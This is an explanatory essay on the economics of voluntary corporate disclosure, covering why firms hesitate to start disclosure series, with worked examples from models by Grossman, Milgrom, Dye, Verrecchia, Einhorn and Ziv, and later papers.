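# Why firms avoid starting disclosure series and what happens when they stop

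## Voluntary disclosure and why silence can be safe

Voluntary disclosure is information that a company publishes although no law requires it, such as a forecast of next quarter's profit or a count of subscribers. If the company publishes the same measure repeatedly, the figures form a disclosure series, and outsiders come to expect the next value. Since the early 1980s, economists and accounting researchers have studied when managers publish such numbers and what investors infer when they do not. Much of this work bears on why some companies prefer never to begin, even when they have a good number that could raise their share price. The question now also applies to AI developers, some of which published their first figures in 2026 on how much AI speeds up their own research, while others published none.

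The most studied voluntary disclosure is earnings guidance, a company's public forecast of its profits, usually per share and often for a single quarter. A reported operating number, such as units sold, measures what has already happened. A manager may not know next quarter's profit, but few investors would believe that a subscription business didn't know how many subscribers it had.

Only a minority of large companies now give quarterly guidance. According to FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that campaigns against the practice, the share of large American companies giving quarterly guidance on earnings per share fell from nearly 50 percent in 2004 to about 21 percent in 2024. It found a share below 1 percent among the European companies in the Eurostoxx index. Counts by the data company FactSet suggest that the American decline ended some time ago, although FCLTGlobal describes the practice as possibly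 on its way out. By early September, 111 companies in the S&P 500 had issued guidance for the third quarter of 2026 (FactSet, *Earnings Insight*, 2026). The averages in *Record-High Number of S&P 500 Technology Companies Issuing Positive EPS Guidance* (Butters, 2026) add up to 106 companies a quarter over the past five years and 100 over the past ten. Many of the companies that continue may do so unwillingly, since most chief executives hate quarterly guidance but feel they must provide it, according to Fortune's *Some CEOs are abandoning the sacred tradition of predicting quarterly profits* (2025).

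### Unravelling

Two papers from 1981 give reason to doubt that any company could benefit from staying silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with no competitors would hide poor quality if the law forbade lying but did not require disclosure. His example is a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The buyers know that the seller knows the number. If the seller leaves the box unlabelled, a rational buyer concludes it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers take a label promising at least six apples to mean exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.

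The same logic applies to a company and its investors. Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and investors know the manager has seen it. If investors expect only companies worth more than 90 to publish, they value a silent company at 45, the average of everything below 90. Every company worth more than 45 would then rather publish. Once those companies do, the average value of the silent ones drops to 22.5, so those worth more than 22.5 publish too, and so on down to zero. Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's Stanford teaching notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give a short proof that it cannot stop halfway. For it to stop, investors' valuation of a silent company would have to equal the average of all the values below that valuation. An average of values below some number is always lower than the number, so no valuation above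 the minimum can hold.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misstate them. In equilibrium, the buyer shows "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds by disclosing everything that matters. Milgrom proves the result differently. The salesman can always reveal all the facts, so whatever he chooses to report must leave the buyer with an opinion at least as high as the truth warrants. Since a rational buyer is right on average, an opinion that is never too low can never be too high either.

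Investors do not generally treat silence this way. About four in five large American companies give no quarterly earnings forecast, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet, according to FCLTGlobal, and investors do not price them as if next quarter's profit will be the worst imaginable. At least one assumption behind unravelling must therefore be false. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But also When*, list the main ones: disclosure is free, outsiders can verify what the company publishes, and everyone knows that the manager has the information. Milgrom had already suggested extending his model to cover costly communication and information whose existence the buyer cannot verify. The two standard explanations of silence developed from those extensions.

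### When disclosure has a cost

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, which builds on work by Boyan Jovanovic, a company pays a fixed cost whenever it discloses. This may be the expense of having an auditor check the figure, or a proprietary cost, which is the harm done when published information helps competitors. The manager publishes only if doing so would raise the company's market price, compared with staying silent, by more than the cost. This creates a disclosure threshold, and the manager publishes values above it and withholds values below it.

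When company values are uniform from 0 to 100 and only companies above a threshold T publish, silent companies are worth T/2 on average, so investors value each of them at T/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T minus the cost of publishing equals T/2, and T is twice the cost. With a cost of 10, companies worth less than 20 stay silent and investors value them at 10. A company worth 15 would be left with only 5 if it published, so it accepts the 10. At a cost of 50 or more, no company publishes, so investors don't mark companies down for silence and value each one at the average of 50.

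Costs of this kind give managers a reason to wish they had never been free to disclose. Disclosure moves value between companies without raising the average price, as Smith points out, so companies as a group lose whatever they spend on it. In the example with a cost of 10, four companies in five publish, and the average company is left with 42 instead of 50. A company would therefore commit to permanent silence before seeing its number, but would want to break that commitment if the number turned out to be 90. Publishing would leave it with 80, while investors who learn nothing from its silence would value it at the average, 50.

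Assuming a fixed cost is crude, because the harm from disclosure often depends on what the company has to disclose. Smith's notes distinguish good news that discourages rivals from good news that attracts them. If a company has found a cheaper way to make its product, disclosing this may persuade competitors to produce less, which helps the company in the product market as well as raising its share price. News of strong demand for a product that others can also make attracts competitors. Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, which Smith summarises, has equilibria in which a company publishes only moderate values and withholds very good news because it would provoke another party into harming the company.

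*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can survive a positive cost if the cost never exceeds the company's value, measured from the worst possible outcome. A cost that shrinks along with the value meets that condition. Even a fixed cost may not stop unravelling if disastrous values are common enough, because investors may then group a silent company with the disasters. But where an equilibrium with some silence also exists, Bertomeu and colleagues argue that it is more plausible than full disclosure, because managers would benefit from persuading investors to interpret silence more favourably.

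In a second paper, *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) assume that investors interpret published figures imperfectly. A company that is only just willing to publish then benefits because investors may mistake it for a better one. This benefit can outweigh a small disclosure cost and lead every company to publish. With larger costs, the model has two equilibria, and in the one with more disclosure, a rise in cost increases disclosure further. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu offer this as a reason why higher measures of proprietary cost are not consistently associated with less disclosure. If they are right, outsiders cannot safely infer whether a company has secrets to protect from whether it discloses.

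### When outsiders doubt that the number exists

Managers withhold many numbers that would be of little use to a competitor. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied information, such as an annual earnings forecast, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One of his explanations for withholding it was that investors are unsure whether the manager has the information, and a manager who doesn't have it cannot prove that. Investors therefore can't tell whether a silent company has nothing to report or something to hide, which protects the companies that are hiding something. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon worked out the model more fully in 1988.

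The illustration shows how much protection this gives. Value is again uniform from 0 to 100, disclosure is free, and the manager holds the number with probability p. Call the threshold T. A silent company may have no number, which happens with probability 1 − p, and is then worth 50 on average. Or its manager may be hiding a number below T, which happens with probability p × T/100, and the company is then worth T/2 on average. Investors cannot tell these cases apart, so they take the weighted average:

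price of silence = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (T/100)]

Because disclosure is free, a manager whose number equals the price of silence is indifferent between publishing and withholding. The threshold and the price of silence are therefore the same number. Putting T on the left-hand side and writing t for T/100 turns the equation into a quadratic:

p t² + 2(1 − p) t − (1 − p) = 0

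Its positive root gives the answer:

T = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

A count of 1,000 companies with p = 0.8, for which the formula gives 30.9, confirms the result. Of these, 200 have no number and are worth 50 on average. Of the 800 that have one, 247 have a number below 30.9 and stay silent, and their average value is about 15.5. The 447 silent companies are therefore worth 30.9 on average, which is what investors pay.

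| Probability that the manager holds the number (p) | Price of silence | Share of silent companies that are hiding a number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47.2 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 30.9 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 18.3 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 90% |

When p is 0.2, a company of average value, 50, loses less than 3 points by staying silent. As p approaches 1, the price of a silent company falls to 0 and unravelling returns. The price falls fastest near the end, dropping about 16 points as p rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and another 31 as p rises from 0.8 to 1. So when disclosure is free, companies can stay silent with little loss in price only while outsiders doubt that the number exists. Even companies with nothing to report lose something. At p = 0.8 they are worth 50 on average but sell for 30.9, because investors cannot distinguish them from companies that are hiding something.

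In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye later changed the assumption about what outsiders know, so that investors sometimes find out whether the company has received information. The disclosure threshold falls steadily as this becomes more likely. The company's general prospects matter much less. Smith shows that when values follow a normal distribution, neither a higher average nor a wider spread changes the probability of disclosure. If investors already know that a company is profitable, they expect a better number from it, and the threshold rises to match.

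Doubt and cost can also work together. Bertomeu and colleagues treat a missing number as one that would be infinitely costly to disclose, which makes both models special cases of a single theory. In the illustration, with p = 0.8 and a cost of 10, their equation for the combined case gives a threshold of 41.8 and a price of silence of 31.8. Adding the cost keeps many more companies silent than doubt alone would, but barely changes how investors value them.

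Smith is sceptical that doubt about what managers know explains silence on earnings guidance, because he finds it hard to see how a company could lack any worthwhile information about its own earnings. He thinks the model fits drug trials better, since outsiders cannot predict when the results will arrive. He also notes that the model fits a manager who knows something but cannot convey it credibly just as well as one who knows nothing. The amount of doubt also changes with circumstances. In April 2025, Fortune argued that economic upheaval had made it an ideal time for chief executives to drop quarterly guidance, because investors would readily accept that next quarter's profits were unknowable. This was a prediction, not a measurement, but it describes a fall in p. A new measure with no agreed method probably leaves outsiders more room for doubt than a profit forecast does.

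What managers publish is a bigger problem for both models. Managers often announce bad news, more often than the standard models allow, according to structural estimates by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu find that a model fits management forecasts better if it assumes that disclosure costs vary from company to company and that investors cannot see them. A manager whose disclosure cost is low may then publish a poor number that another would withhold.

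Neither model fully explains why a company with a good number would stay silent. In the model where disclosure is free and investors doubt that the manager has a number, the threshold for disclosure is always below the average value, so a manager with an above-average number publishes it. When p is 0.2, a company worth 70 gains 22.8 by publishing. A high disclosure cost could keep that company silent, since at a cost of 40 every company worth less than 80 withholds its number. Without such a cost, its reason for silence must come from later periods, when investors who have seen one figure no longer doubt that the company can produce the next.

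## A model of how one disclosure changes the meaning of later silence

When a company publishes a figure, investors also learn that its manager is able to produce one. Einhorn and Ziv (2008), in *Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures*, modeled a company that chooses whether to disclose in each period. They concluded that a company that discloses makes an "implicit commitment" to disclose similar information later, and that managers who foresee this are less willing to begin. The commitment comes from investors' reactions rather than from a law or contract, because investors treat silence more harshly once they know that the manager had something to publish last time.

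### How the model works

The model combines the two standard explanations of silence, the cost of disclosure and investors' doubt about whether the manager has the information. Each period, the manager may receive a private signal about that period's cash flow, the money the business generates, but investors can't see whether the signal has arrived. A manager without a signal can only stay silent, while a manager with one can either stay silent or publish it truthfully at a known cost to the company. Investors then price the company, and the actual cash flow becomes public at the end of the period.

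Cash flows in different periods are independent, so a good one does not predict another. The periods are connected only through the information endowment, meaning whether the manager holds a signal. This follows a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose a manager who is informed now has a 0.8 chance of being informed next period, and a manager who is uninformed now has a 0.2 chance. Each state then lasts five periods on average. If both chances were 0.5, knowing the current state would not help predict the next one. Some persistence is realistic, because a company with a system for counting its users this quarter will probably still have it next quarter.

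Investors must infer from the company's history whether its manager is informed. Only an informed manager can publish, so after a disclosure the chance that the manager will be informed next period is 0.8, whatever happened earlier. After a silence, investors look to the cash flow. If it is high, an informed manager would probably have received a good signal and published it, so the silence suggests that no signal arrived. A low cash flow is weaker evidence of this, because a manager with a bad signal would also have stayed silent. When a company stays silent for years while reporting good results, investors therefore come to believe that its manager probably has no information to disclose, and they mark the company down less for its next silence.

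An informed manager who understands this has three reasons to hesitate before publishing:

- **Later disclosure costs.** Once silence fetches a lower price, the company will publish more often and pay the cost each time. Investors anticipate these payments and deduct them from today's price.
- **A lower price for later silence.** The manager will sometimes have no signal, or a poor one, and investors will then value the silent company at less than they would have done without the earlier disclosure.
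- **More volatile prices.** The share price of a company that publishes often follows its signals up and down, whereas a silent company sells for the same price whatever its manager knows.

If a manager cares only about today's price, the later disclosure costs are the only deterrent, because today's price already reflects them. The lower price for silence also matters to managers who care about future prices, and the volatility matters if they dislike risk too. If disclosure were free and the manager ignored the future, the decision would be the same as in a one-period model, except that investors would use the company's history to judge how likely the manager is to be informed.

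In the model, companies that disclosed last period tend to disclose again, a pattern called stickiness. One reason is that investors treat silence more harshly after a disclosure. Another reason, unrelated to any commitment, is that companies that disclosed last time are more likely to have something to disclose now. *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* attributes 70.3 percent of the persistence in management forecasting to past disclosure itself, while *Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning* attributes 17 to 27 percent to investors' uncertainty about profitability.

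### A worked example with two periods

The earlier illustration, in which a company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and disclosure is free, can show how large these effects might be. Suppose that the manager is informed with probability 0.8 in period 1 and ignores the future. The company's price if the manager stays silent is then 30.9, and an informed manager discloses any higher value. In period 2 the company has a new value, unrelated to the old one, and the information endowment persists with the same chances of 0.8 and 0.2.

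If the company publishes in period 1, investors know that the manager was informed. The chance that the manager is informed in period 2 is again 0.8, and the price if the company stays silent is again 30.9.

If the company is silent, investors first need the probability that it was hiding a number. By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of being informed and silent divided by the total probability of silence:

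(0.8 × 0.309) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.309) = 0.247 / 0.447 = 0.553

They then apply the Markov chain to both possibilities:

0.553 × 0.8 + 0.447 × 0.2 = 0.532

In the earlier count of 1,000 companies, 447 were silent in period 1. About 198 of the 247 that were hiding a number and 40 of the 200 that had none would have informed managers in period 2, for a total of 238 out of 447, or 0.532. Putting 0.532 into the one-period formula gives a price of silence of about 40.6. A company that is silent in period 2 is therefore worth almost 10 points less to investors if it published in period 1 than if it did not. Disclosure is also sticky in this example, since a company publishes in period 2 about 55 percent of the time if it published in period 1 and about 32 percent of the time if it did not.

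This calculation leaves out the cash flow that becomes public in Einhorn and Ziv's model. If investors learn after period 1 that the silent company was worth 70, they can infer that its manager was uninformed, because an informed manager would have published that value. The chance of being informed in period 2 is then only 0.2, and the company's price if it stays silent rises to 47.2. If the company turns out to have been worth 20, investors learn nothing from the silence, because every manager would have stayed silent at that value. They still put the chance that the manager was informed in period 1 at 0.8, which makes it 0.68 for period 2, and the company's price if it stays silent is 36.1.

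Repeating the calculation over several periods, again without public results, shows how a reputation for having nothing to say builds up:

| Silent periods since the last disclosure | Chance that the manager is now informed | Price of silence now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 43.9 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 45.0 |
| Many | 0.30 | 45.6 |

One disclosure takes a company from the bottom row back to the top. A single silent period restores about two-thirds of the loss. If real investors reasoned this way, a company that stopped disclosing would suffer most in its first silent period and much less afterwards.

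So far the model has assumed that the manager ignores the future. A manager who hides a number in period 1 has a 0.8 chance of being informed in period 2, but investors think the chance is only 0.53. They therefore mark the company down too little if it is silent in period 2, and the manager can exploit this by publishing good numbers and hiding bad ones. The company's average price in period 2 is then 54.7, against 50 for a company that published in period 1. Managers who really had no number in period 1 bear the loss, since their companies sell for an average of only 44.2.

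If the manager cares equally about the prices in both periods, this advantage raises the disclosure threshold in period 1 from 30.9 to about 35.5. The effect is larger for a company in the bottom row of the table, whose threshold rises from 45.6 to about 53. This new threshold is above the average value of 50, which is impossible in the one-period model with free disclosure. A manager whose number is 52 stays silent even though publishing it would raise the period 1 price by about 6 points.

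A manager whose number is 70 still publishes, because publishing raises today's price by about 24 points and lowers the expected price next period by only about 7. A manager who cared about more periods would be deterred more, but each further period adds less because the influence of the first disclosure fades. The chance of being informed is 0.68 two periods after an informed period and 0.61 after three, approaching the long-run average of 0.5. With these numbers, the model easily explains why a company would withhold mildly good news, but less easily why it would withhold excellent news.

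Disclosure costs and risk add slightly to the deterrent in this example. If each disclosure costs 10, a company has about a 47 percent chance of paying that cost in period 2 if it published in period 1, and about a 29 percent chance if it did not. Investors therefore deduct 1.7 points more from the price of a company that publishes, which raises the period 1 threshold from 41.8 to about 44, even for a manager who cares only about today's price. The period 2 price also varies more after a disclosure. When disclosure is free, the standard deviation of that price is about 23 after a disclosure, compared with about 19 for a manager who hid a number in period 1 and remains likely to be informed.

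*How often do managers withhold information?* (Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, 2020) fits a model with a persistent information endowment to annual earnings forecasts. It estimates that managers are unable to disclose 35 percent of the time and that informed managers withhold what they know 17 percent of the time. Out of 100 managers, then, 35 cannot disclose and about 11 withhold information, so roughly a quarter of the silent managers are informed. In the uniform example, with the same 65 percent chance of being informed, 37 percent of informed managers would withhold, more than twice the estimated share.

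The estimates vary a good deal with the model. Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022), in *The dynamics of concealment*, fitted a model in which managers build reputations over time. They found that managers have superior information about half of the time and that companies conceal information about 40 percent of the time. The two studies may not measure concealment against the same base, but both imply that investors have real doubt about what silent managers know, and Einhorn and Ziv's mechanism depends on that doubt.

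### Which companies resist starting most

Einhorn and Ziv predict that the commitment most strongly deters companies with a long history of silence and impressive past performance. Investors have repeatedly seen good results arrive at these companies without an earlier announcement, and have concluded that the manager usually doesn't know them in advance. One disclosure would end that belief. A company that published last period has little of this reputation left to protect.

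They also expect a larger effect when the business and its information environment are stable and predictable, because what investors learn about the manager today is then a better guide to what the manager will know later. If the chances in the example were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the price when the manager stays silent would be 38.7 just after a disclosure and 42.5 after a long silence. With chances of 0.95 and 0.05, the prices would be 18.3 and 48.8. A company in a rapidly changing business could more plausibly say that it had a figure last quarter but has none now.

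The managers most reluctant to start should be those who expect to stay long and those who are most risk-averse. A chief executive about to retire or sell shares gains from a higher share price today and leaves a successor with the lower price that follows silence. This prediction complicates campaigners' view that quarterly guidance is a symptom of short-term thinking, because patient managers may avoid guidance simply to keep the freedom to say nothing.

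If the model is right, silence from a successful company that has never published a figure is only weak evidence of bad news. But the prediction about stability may not hold for a very predictable business, because its manager can usually forecast profits and investors know this. If investors are already certain that the manager is informed, the company has no reputation for ignorance to protect, and unravelling returns. Smith's objection to the one-period model, that a company could hardly lack any useful information about its own earnings, therefore applies to this case too. The model fits best when outsiders don't yet know whether a company can produce the figure, but would expect it to keep that ability once it had shown it.

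*Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb, 2011) reached a related conclusion. An informed sender can gain by concealing good news along with bad, or by concealing some good news and disclosing some bad, so that others stop linking silence to bad news. They then become less sceptical of past silences as well as future ones. Grubb applied the model to Google's choice not to give analysts quarterly earnings guidance, and to Tony Blair's reticence about his son's vaccine record during the British scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

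### Relaxing the assumptions

Einhorn and Ziv assume that managers tell the truth when they publish. Real managers can exaggerate, but this need not change who discloses. In a one-period model where exaggeration is costly, the disclosure threshold is the same as when managers must be truthful. A manager at the threshold does not exaggerate. Managers with better numbers exaggerate more, up to a limit, and investors who understand this subtract the excess. If exaggeration cost nothing, investors would ignore the figures and no company would pay to publish one.

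The disclosure precedent, the expectation of further figures that a first one creates, depends on managers being unable to invent a figure when they have none. They may slant a real figure, but if they could invent one, a disclosure would no longer prove that the manager was informed, and investors would have less reason to be suspicious of the next silence. Earnings forecasts offer some protection against invention because investors can soon compare them with the actual profit, but measures that only the company can calculate offer less.

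The assumption of independent cash flows matters more. *Disclosing a Random Walk* (Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz, 2024) studies a company whose value persists, changing by an unpredictable amount each period. In each period, the manager learns the value with a fixed probability, regardless of what happened before, so the information endowment does not persist. Investors see the value only if the manager publishes it. Einhorn and Ziv instead assume a persistent endowment and independent cash flows that become public at the end of each period.

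When a company's value persists from one period to the next, managers disclose more than they would if they cared only about today's share price, and they sometimes publish numbers that lower it. If the company is worth exactly the price investors would set if the manager stayed silent, publishing leaves today's price unchanged. But it also tells investors the current value, so next period they have to allow for only one further change. If the manager stays silent, investors must also allow for bad news the manager may already be hiding. That makes very low values more plausible and lowers the price they would set if the manager were silent next period. The manager therefore prefers to publish, and so does a manager whose number is slightly lower. Between disclosures, the share price drifts down.

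This reverses Einhorn and Ziv's prediction that managers with long horizons are the most reluctant to disclose. In the two-period version of the model, managers are most likely to disclose when they care only about the final price. The result still holds if the value tends to grow or to return to an average. It does not hold if managers can disclose only the latest change in value and not its level, in which case they behave as they would in a one-period model. The result also depends on the assumption that managers cannot publish old information later. Kremer and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that late disclosure would be evidence of having broken American securities rules.

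Which model fits better depends on the figure. Companies must eventually report their quarterly profits, as in Einhorn and Ziv's model, although profits in neighbouring quarters are rarely independent. A subscriber count need never become public, and this quarter's count is a good guide to the next, which is closer to the model of Kremer and colleagues. Yet a company that has published one count can hardly claim that it no longer has the figure, so the first disclosure also sets a strong precedent. A company deciding whether to publish its subscriber count therefore has a reason to do so early, before suspicion accumulates, and a reason never to start. Neither model includes both forces, so we cannot use either to judge which is stronger.

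Einhorn and Ziv assume that everyone knows what disclosure costs a company, so committing to more of it brings the company no benefit. Bird (2018), in *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs*, instead assumes that only the company knows its cost, which stays the same over two periods. Publishing still creates a commitment, because investors infer that the cost is low and judge later silence more harshly. But they also value a low-cost company more highly, since it will spend less on future disclosures. A company may therefore publish even a poor profit to show that its disclosure costs are low.

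In Bird's model, looking ahead generally makes companies with low disclosure costs more likely to disclose and companies with high costs less likely to. If costs vary widely but are low on average, and companies discount the future more heavily than investors do, every company discloses everything. So a company whose disclosure costs will stay low may welcome the commitment to keep disclosing, which Einhorn and Ziv expect it to avoid.

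## Other models: reputation, timing and the fear of lawsuits

Bird's companies publish poor numbers to show that disclosure costs them little. A manager might also publish poor numbers to look honest. Beyer and Dye (2012), in *Reputation management and the disclosure of earnings forecasts*, modelled managers who care whether investors think they are candid. In their model, a disclosure can reduce the penalty for later silence, the opposite of what Einhorn and Ziv predict.

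### A reputation for being forthcoming

In one model of reputation, a forthcoming manager publishes every earnings forecast he receives, while a strategic manager publishes only when it serves his interests. In each of two periods, the manager may receive a forecast, and the actual result becomes public at the end of the period. Investors then update his reputation, which is the probability they assign to his being forthcoming. Publishing a bad forecast improves his reputation, but publishing a good one does little for it because either kind of manager would have done so.

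The uniform illustration shows what this does to the price of silence. Suppose that half of all managers are forthcoming, that every manager has a 0.8 chance of holding a number in each period regardless of the past, and that strategic managers don't yet think about their reputations. The price of silence in period 1 is then 36.6 instead of 30.9, because half of the managers would never hide a number. What happens in period 1 determines the price of silence in period 2:

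| Period 1 | Chance that the manager is forthcoming | Price of silence in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a number below 36.6 | 100% | 50.0 |
| Published a number above 36.6 | 50% | 36.6 |
| Silent, then a result above 36.6 | 50% | 36.6 |
| Silent, then a result below 36.6 | 17% | 32.4 |

The last row follows from a count. Of 1,000 managers whose companies are worth 20, 600 stay silent: the 200 who don't have the number and the 400 strategic managers who do. Only 100 of those 600 are forthcoming.

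A strategic manager who publishes a bad number instead of hiding it raises his company's expected price in period 2 by about 9 points. If he cares equally about both periods, he will publish anything above about 27, even though the price in period 1 would be 36.6 if he stayed silent. But once investors expect this, publishing a 30 no longer proves that he is forthcoming. According to Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers' Reputations* (2013), Beyer and Dye had this problem in the first version of their model, where strategic managers wanted to publish forecasts just below the cutoff at which investors expected them to stop publishing. They solved it by letting managers be forthcoming in some periods and strategic in others, so that one bad forecast improves a manager's reputation but doesn't settle it permanently.

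Reputation therefore gives a company a reason to start disclosing, but mainly when its first number is poor. Managers whom investors trust can later exploit that trust by withholding or delaying bad news. This only works while investors think a silent manager might have nothing to report. If everyone knows that a company counts its subscribers, a forthcoming manager would never skip a count, so the first missing figure would destroy the reputation built by the earlier ones.

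A researcher could test the two theories against each other by comparing companies that stop forecasting after publishing bad forecasts with those that stop after publishing only good ones. Beyer and Dye's model implies that investors should treat the first group more leniently. In Einhorn and Ziv's model, the content of the earlier forecast doesn't matter, because any disclosure shows that the manager was informed. The theories also differ on stable businesses. Einhorn and Ziv expect stability to make managers more reluctant to disclose, while Beyer and Dye advise managers who want a good reputation to disclose more aggressively if their earnings are very persistent. The two kinds of stability differ somewhat, because Einhorn and Ziv's prediction depends on whether the manager stays informed.

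Reputation can matter only if some managers are forthcoming. In *The dynamics of concealment*, Bertomeu and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of companies manage information strategically, which leaves 20 percent that do not. They also estimated that managers are informed roughly half of the time. With these two estimates, the price of a silent firm in the uniform illustration is 42.7, and a manager who proved himself forthcoming would raise it to 50.

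Their estimate that companies conceal information about 40 percent of the time is harder to interpret. If strategic managers are informed as often as others, informed strategic managers make up only 40 percent of all cases, so they would have to hide everything to produce that figure. It makes more sense as a share of the cases in which a strategic manager is informed. In the illustration, managers conceal information in 43 percent of those cases. Bertomeu and colleagues estimate that concealment increases market uncertainty by just under 8 percent, while the 2020 study by Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic of how often managers withhold information estimated that it increases investors' uncertainty about earnings by 3 percent. By either estimate, investors seem to lose much less information to concealment than the theory might suggest.

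In *Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, Cianciaruso and Sridhar (2018) model a manager who can verify current earnings but not growth prospects, and find that he may publish weak earnings early to signal strong growth. They cite a survey in which companies that said they released bad news faster than good had average sales growth of 9.4 percent, compared with −0.9 percent for companies that said they did the reverse. That fits their model, although fast-growing companies may simply find bad news easier to admit.

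### Several pieces of news

Most companies could publish more than one number. Guttman and colleagues model a manager who may learn two signals, such as revenues and costs, about a company whose value doesn't change. He may learn either signal in period 1, and he has another chance in period 2 to learn any he missed. Disclosure is free, and investors can't see when he learned a signal. If he publishes only one signal, the company's price at the end of period 2 is at least as high when he publishes it in period 2 as when he publishes it in period 1. This is surprising because prompt disclosure looks more honest.

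The explanation lies in what investors infer about the other signal. Suppose the manager has a 0.5 chance of learning each missing signal in each period, and investors who have seen a strong first signal think the second is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Take 1,000 companies that published the first signal in period 1. By the end of period 2, 750 of their managers know the second signal and publish it if it is above 33.3. That leaves 250 managers hiding signals that average 16.7 and 250 uninformed managers whose signals average 50. Investors therefore value an unpublished second signal at 33.3.

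Suppose that the managers learned the first signal only in period 2 and published it then, but half of them already knew the second signal in period 1. In period 1, investors had not yet seen the strong first signal and expected less of the company, so a manager who knew the second signal would have published it alone if it was above, say, 20. Since the company published nothing then, investors can rule out signals between 20 and 33.3 that were learned early, which a company in the first group could still be hiding. Ruling out these worse-than-average signals raises investors' estimate to about 34.4.

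The gain from waiting is small in this example, but it gives a manager another reason not to start. He may also learn something better in the meantime. Managers who care more about the short-term price, for instance because they are about to issue shares or expect a takeover bid, publish earlier. Einhorn and Ziv make a similar prediction about short horizons for a different reason. In their model, a patient manager holds back because of how investors will treat silence about future cash flows, whereas in Guttman and colleagues' model he holds back because of how they will interpret silence about a second fact that may already exist. The test would be to compare companies that published the same single fact at different times and see whether the later ones sell for more once both have published.

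An earlier draft by Guttman and colleagues, from 2011, adds that investors view a first disclosure less favorably if nothing follows it. In the example, investors value the undisclosed signal at 41.4 immediately after an early disclosure and at 33.3 a period later, because the manager has had longer to learn it. A company that publishes its number of users but not its revenue per user might face the same growing suspicion. The model doesn't describe a disclosure series, though, because the manager can publish each signal only once.

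### News that goes out of date

When a company's value changes over time, an early disclosure can make later silence less damaging to its price, as in Kremer and colleagues' model. Aghamolla and An (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure with Evolving News*, found the same for managers who always have the number but must pay to publish it. After a silence, investors estimate next period's value from the average of the values the company might have been hiding, adjusted for the dividends they have seen since. That average is below the true value of a company that is only just willing to publish, so its manager accepts a lower price today to publish.

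Aghamolla and An conclude that a company that discloses now is less likely to disclose next period, whereas Einhorn and Ziv predict that it is more likely to. For earnings forecasts, the evidence in *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* favours Einhorn and Ziv's prediction. *Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning* also found long-lasting effects. According to Chicago Booth Review, if pessimistic investors make a company 10 percent more likely to disclose this year, it is also 10 percent more likely to do so next year and 8 percent more likely in the fifth year. The protective effect that Aghamolla and An describe may still exist, but something else outweighs it in annual forecasts.

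A recent model gives reason to doubt that a precedent forms at all. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, Kolb and Zhou (2026) studied a business that switches at random between a good and a bad state. At an unknown date the manager receives one piece of evidence about its state, which he can publish at any time afterwards. If the evidence carries a verifiable date, he publishes good news immediately, since waiting can't make it look fresher, and holds bad news until it is old enough not to hurt.

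For example, suppose that each state lasts two years on average. If investors learn that the business was in the bad state a year ago, they estimate a 32 percent chance that it is in the good state now. If the evidence is two years old, they estimate 43 percent. If silence has already lowered their estimate to 40 percent, the manager can publish the bad news without harm once it is about 19 months old.

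In this setting, investors also stop treating silence as bad news after a disclosure, because they know that no more evidence is coming. Einhorn and Ziv reach the opposite result because their manager may receive a new signal every period. The comparison suggests that a company could limit the precedent it sets by publishing a dated, one-time study instead of adding a measure to its quarterly results. But this would work only if investors believed the company would not repeat the measurement.

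When evidence carries no date, a patient manager has a reason to hold back good news, even if publishing it would immediately improve investors' opinion. He can present it later as new, which helps him for longer. This is one of the few explanations for withholding a clearly good number that doesn't require a disclosure cost, but it applies only while investors already think well of the company.

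A rival's first disclosure can matter as much as a company's own. Aghamolla and An describe a 1995 model by Ronald Dye and Sri Sridhar in which companies tend to receive information at the same time. As more of them publish, investors become more confident that the silent companies have the information too, and value those companies less. This can prompt more companies to disclose, and one that has never published anything may lose its best excuse for silence, which is that it has no information to publish.

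### The threat of lawsuits

In all of these models, hiding bad news hurts managers only through the share price. In practice, shareholders can also sue them for it. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) analyses how this risk changes what investors infer from silence. The company in the model is worth either a high or a low amount, here 100 or 0, and its manager always knows which. Only good news is costly to publish.

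Without lawsuits, the share price starts at 100 and drifts down as investors allow for the chance that the company has deteriorated. Eventually it falls far enough that investors expect a healthy company to pay for a new disclosure. If the manager publishes good news, the price returns to 100. If he doesn't, it drops to 0. Silence therefore does little harm soon after a disclosure but great harm when the next one is due. An earlier paper, Marinovic and Varas's *The Timing and Frequency of Corporate Disclosures* (2014), describes the result as a regular pattern of disclosure that a company can't break without a sharp fall in its share price. Investors in this model judge silence by asking whether a healthy company would have published by now, whereas those in Einhorn and Ziv's model ask whether the manager is still informed.

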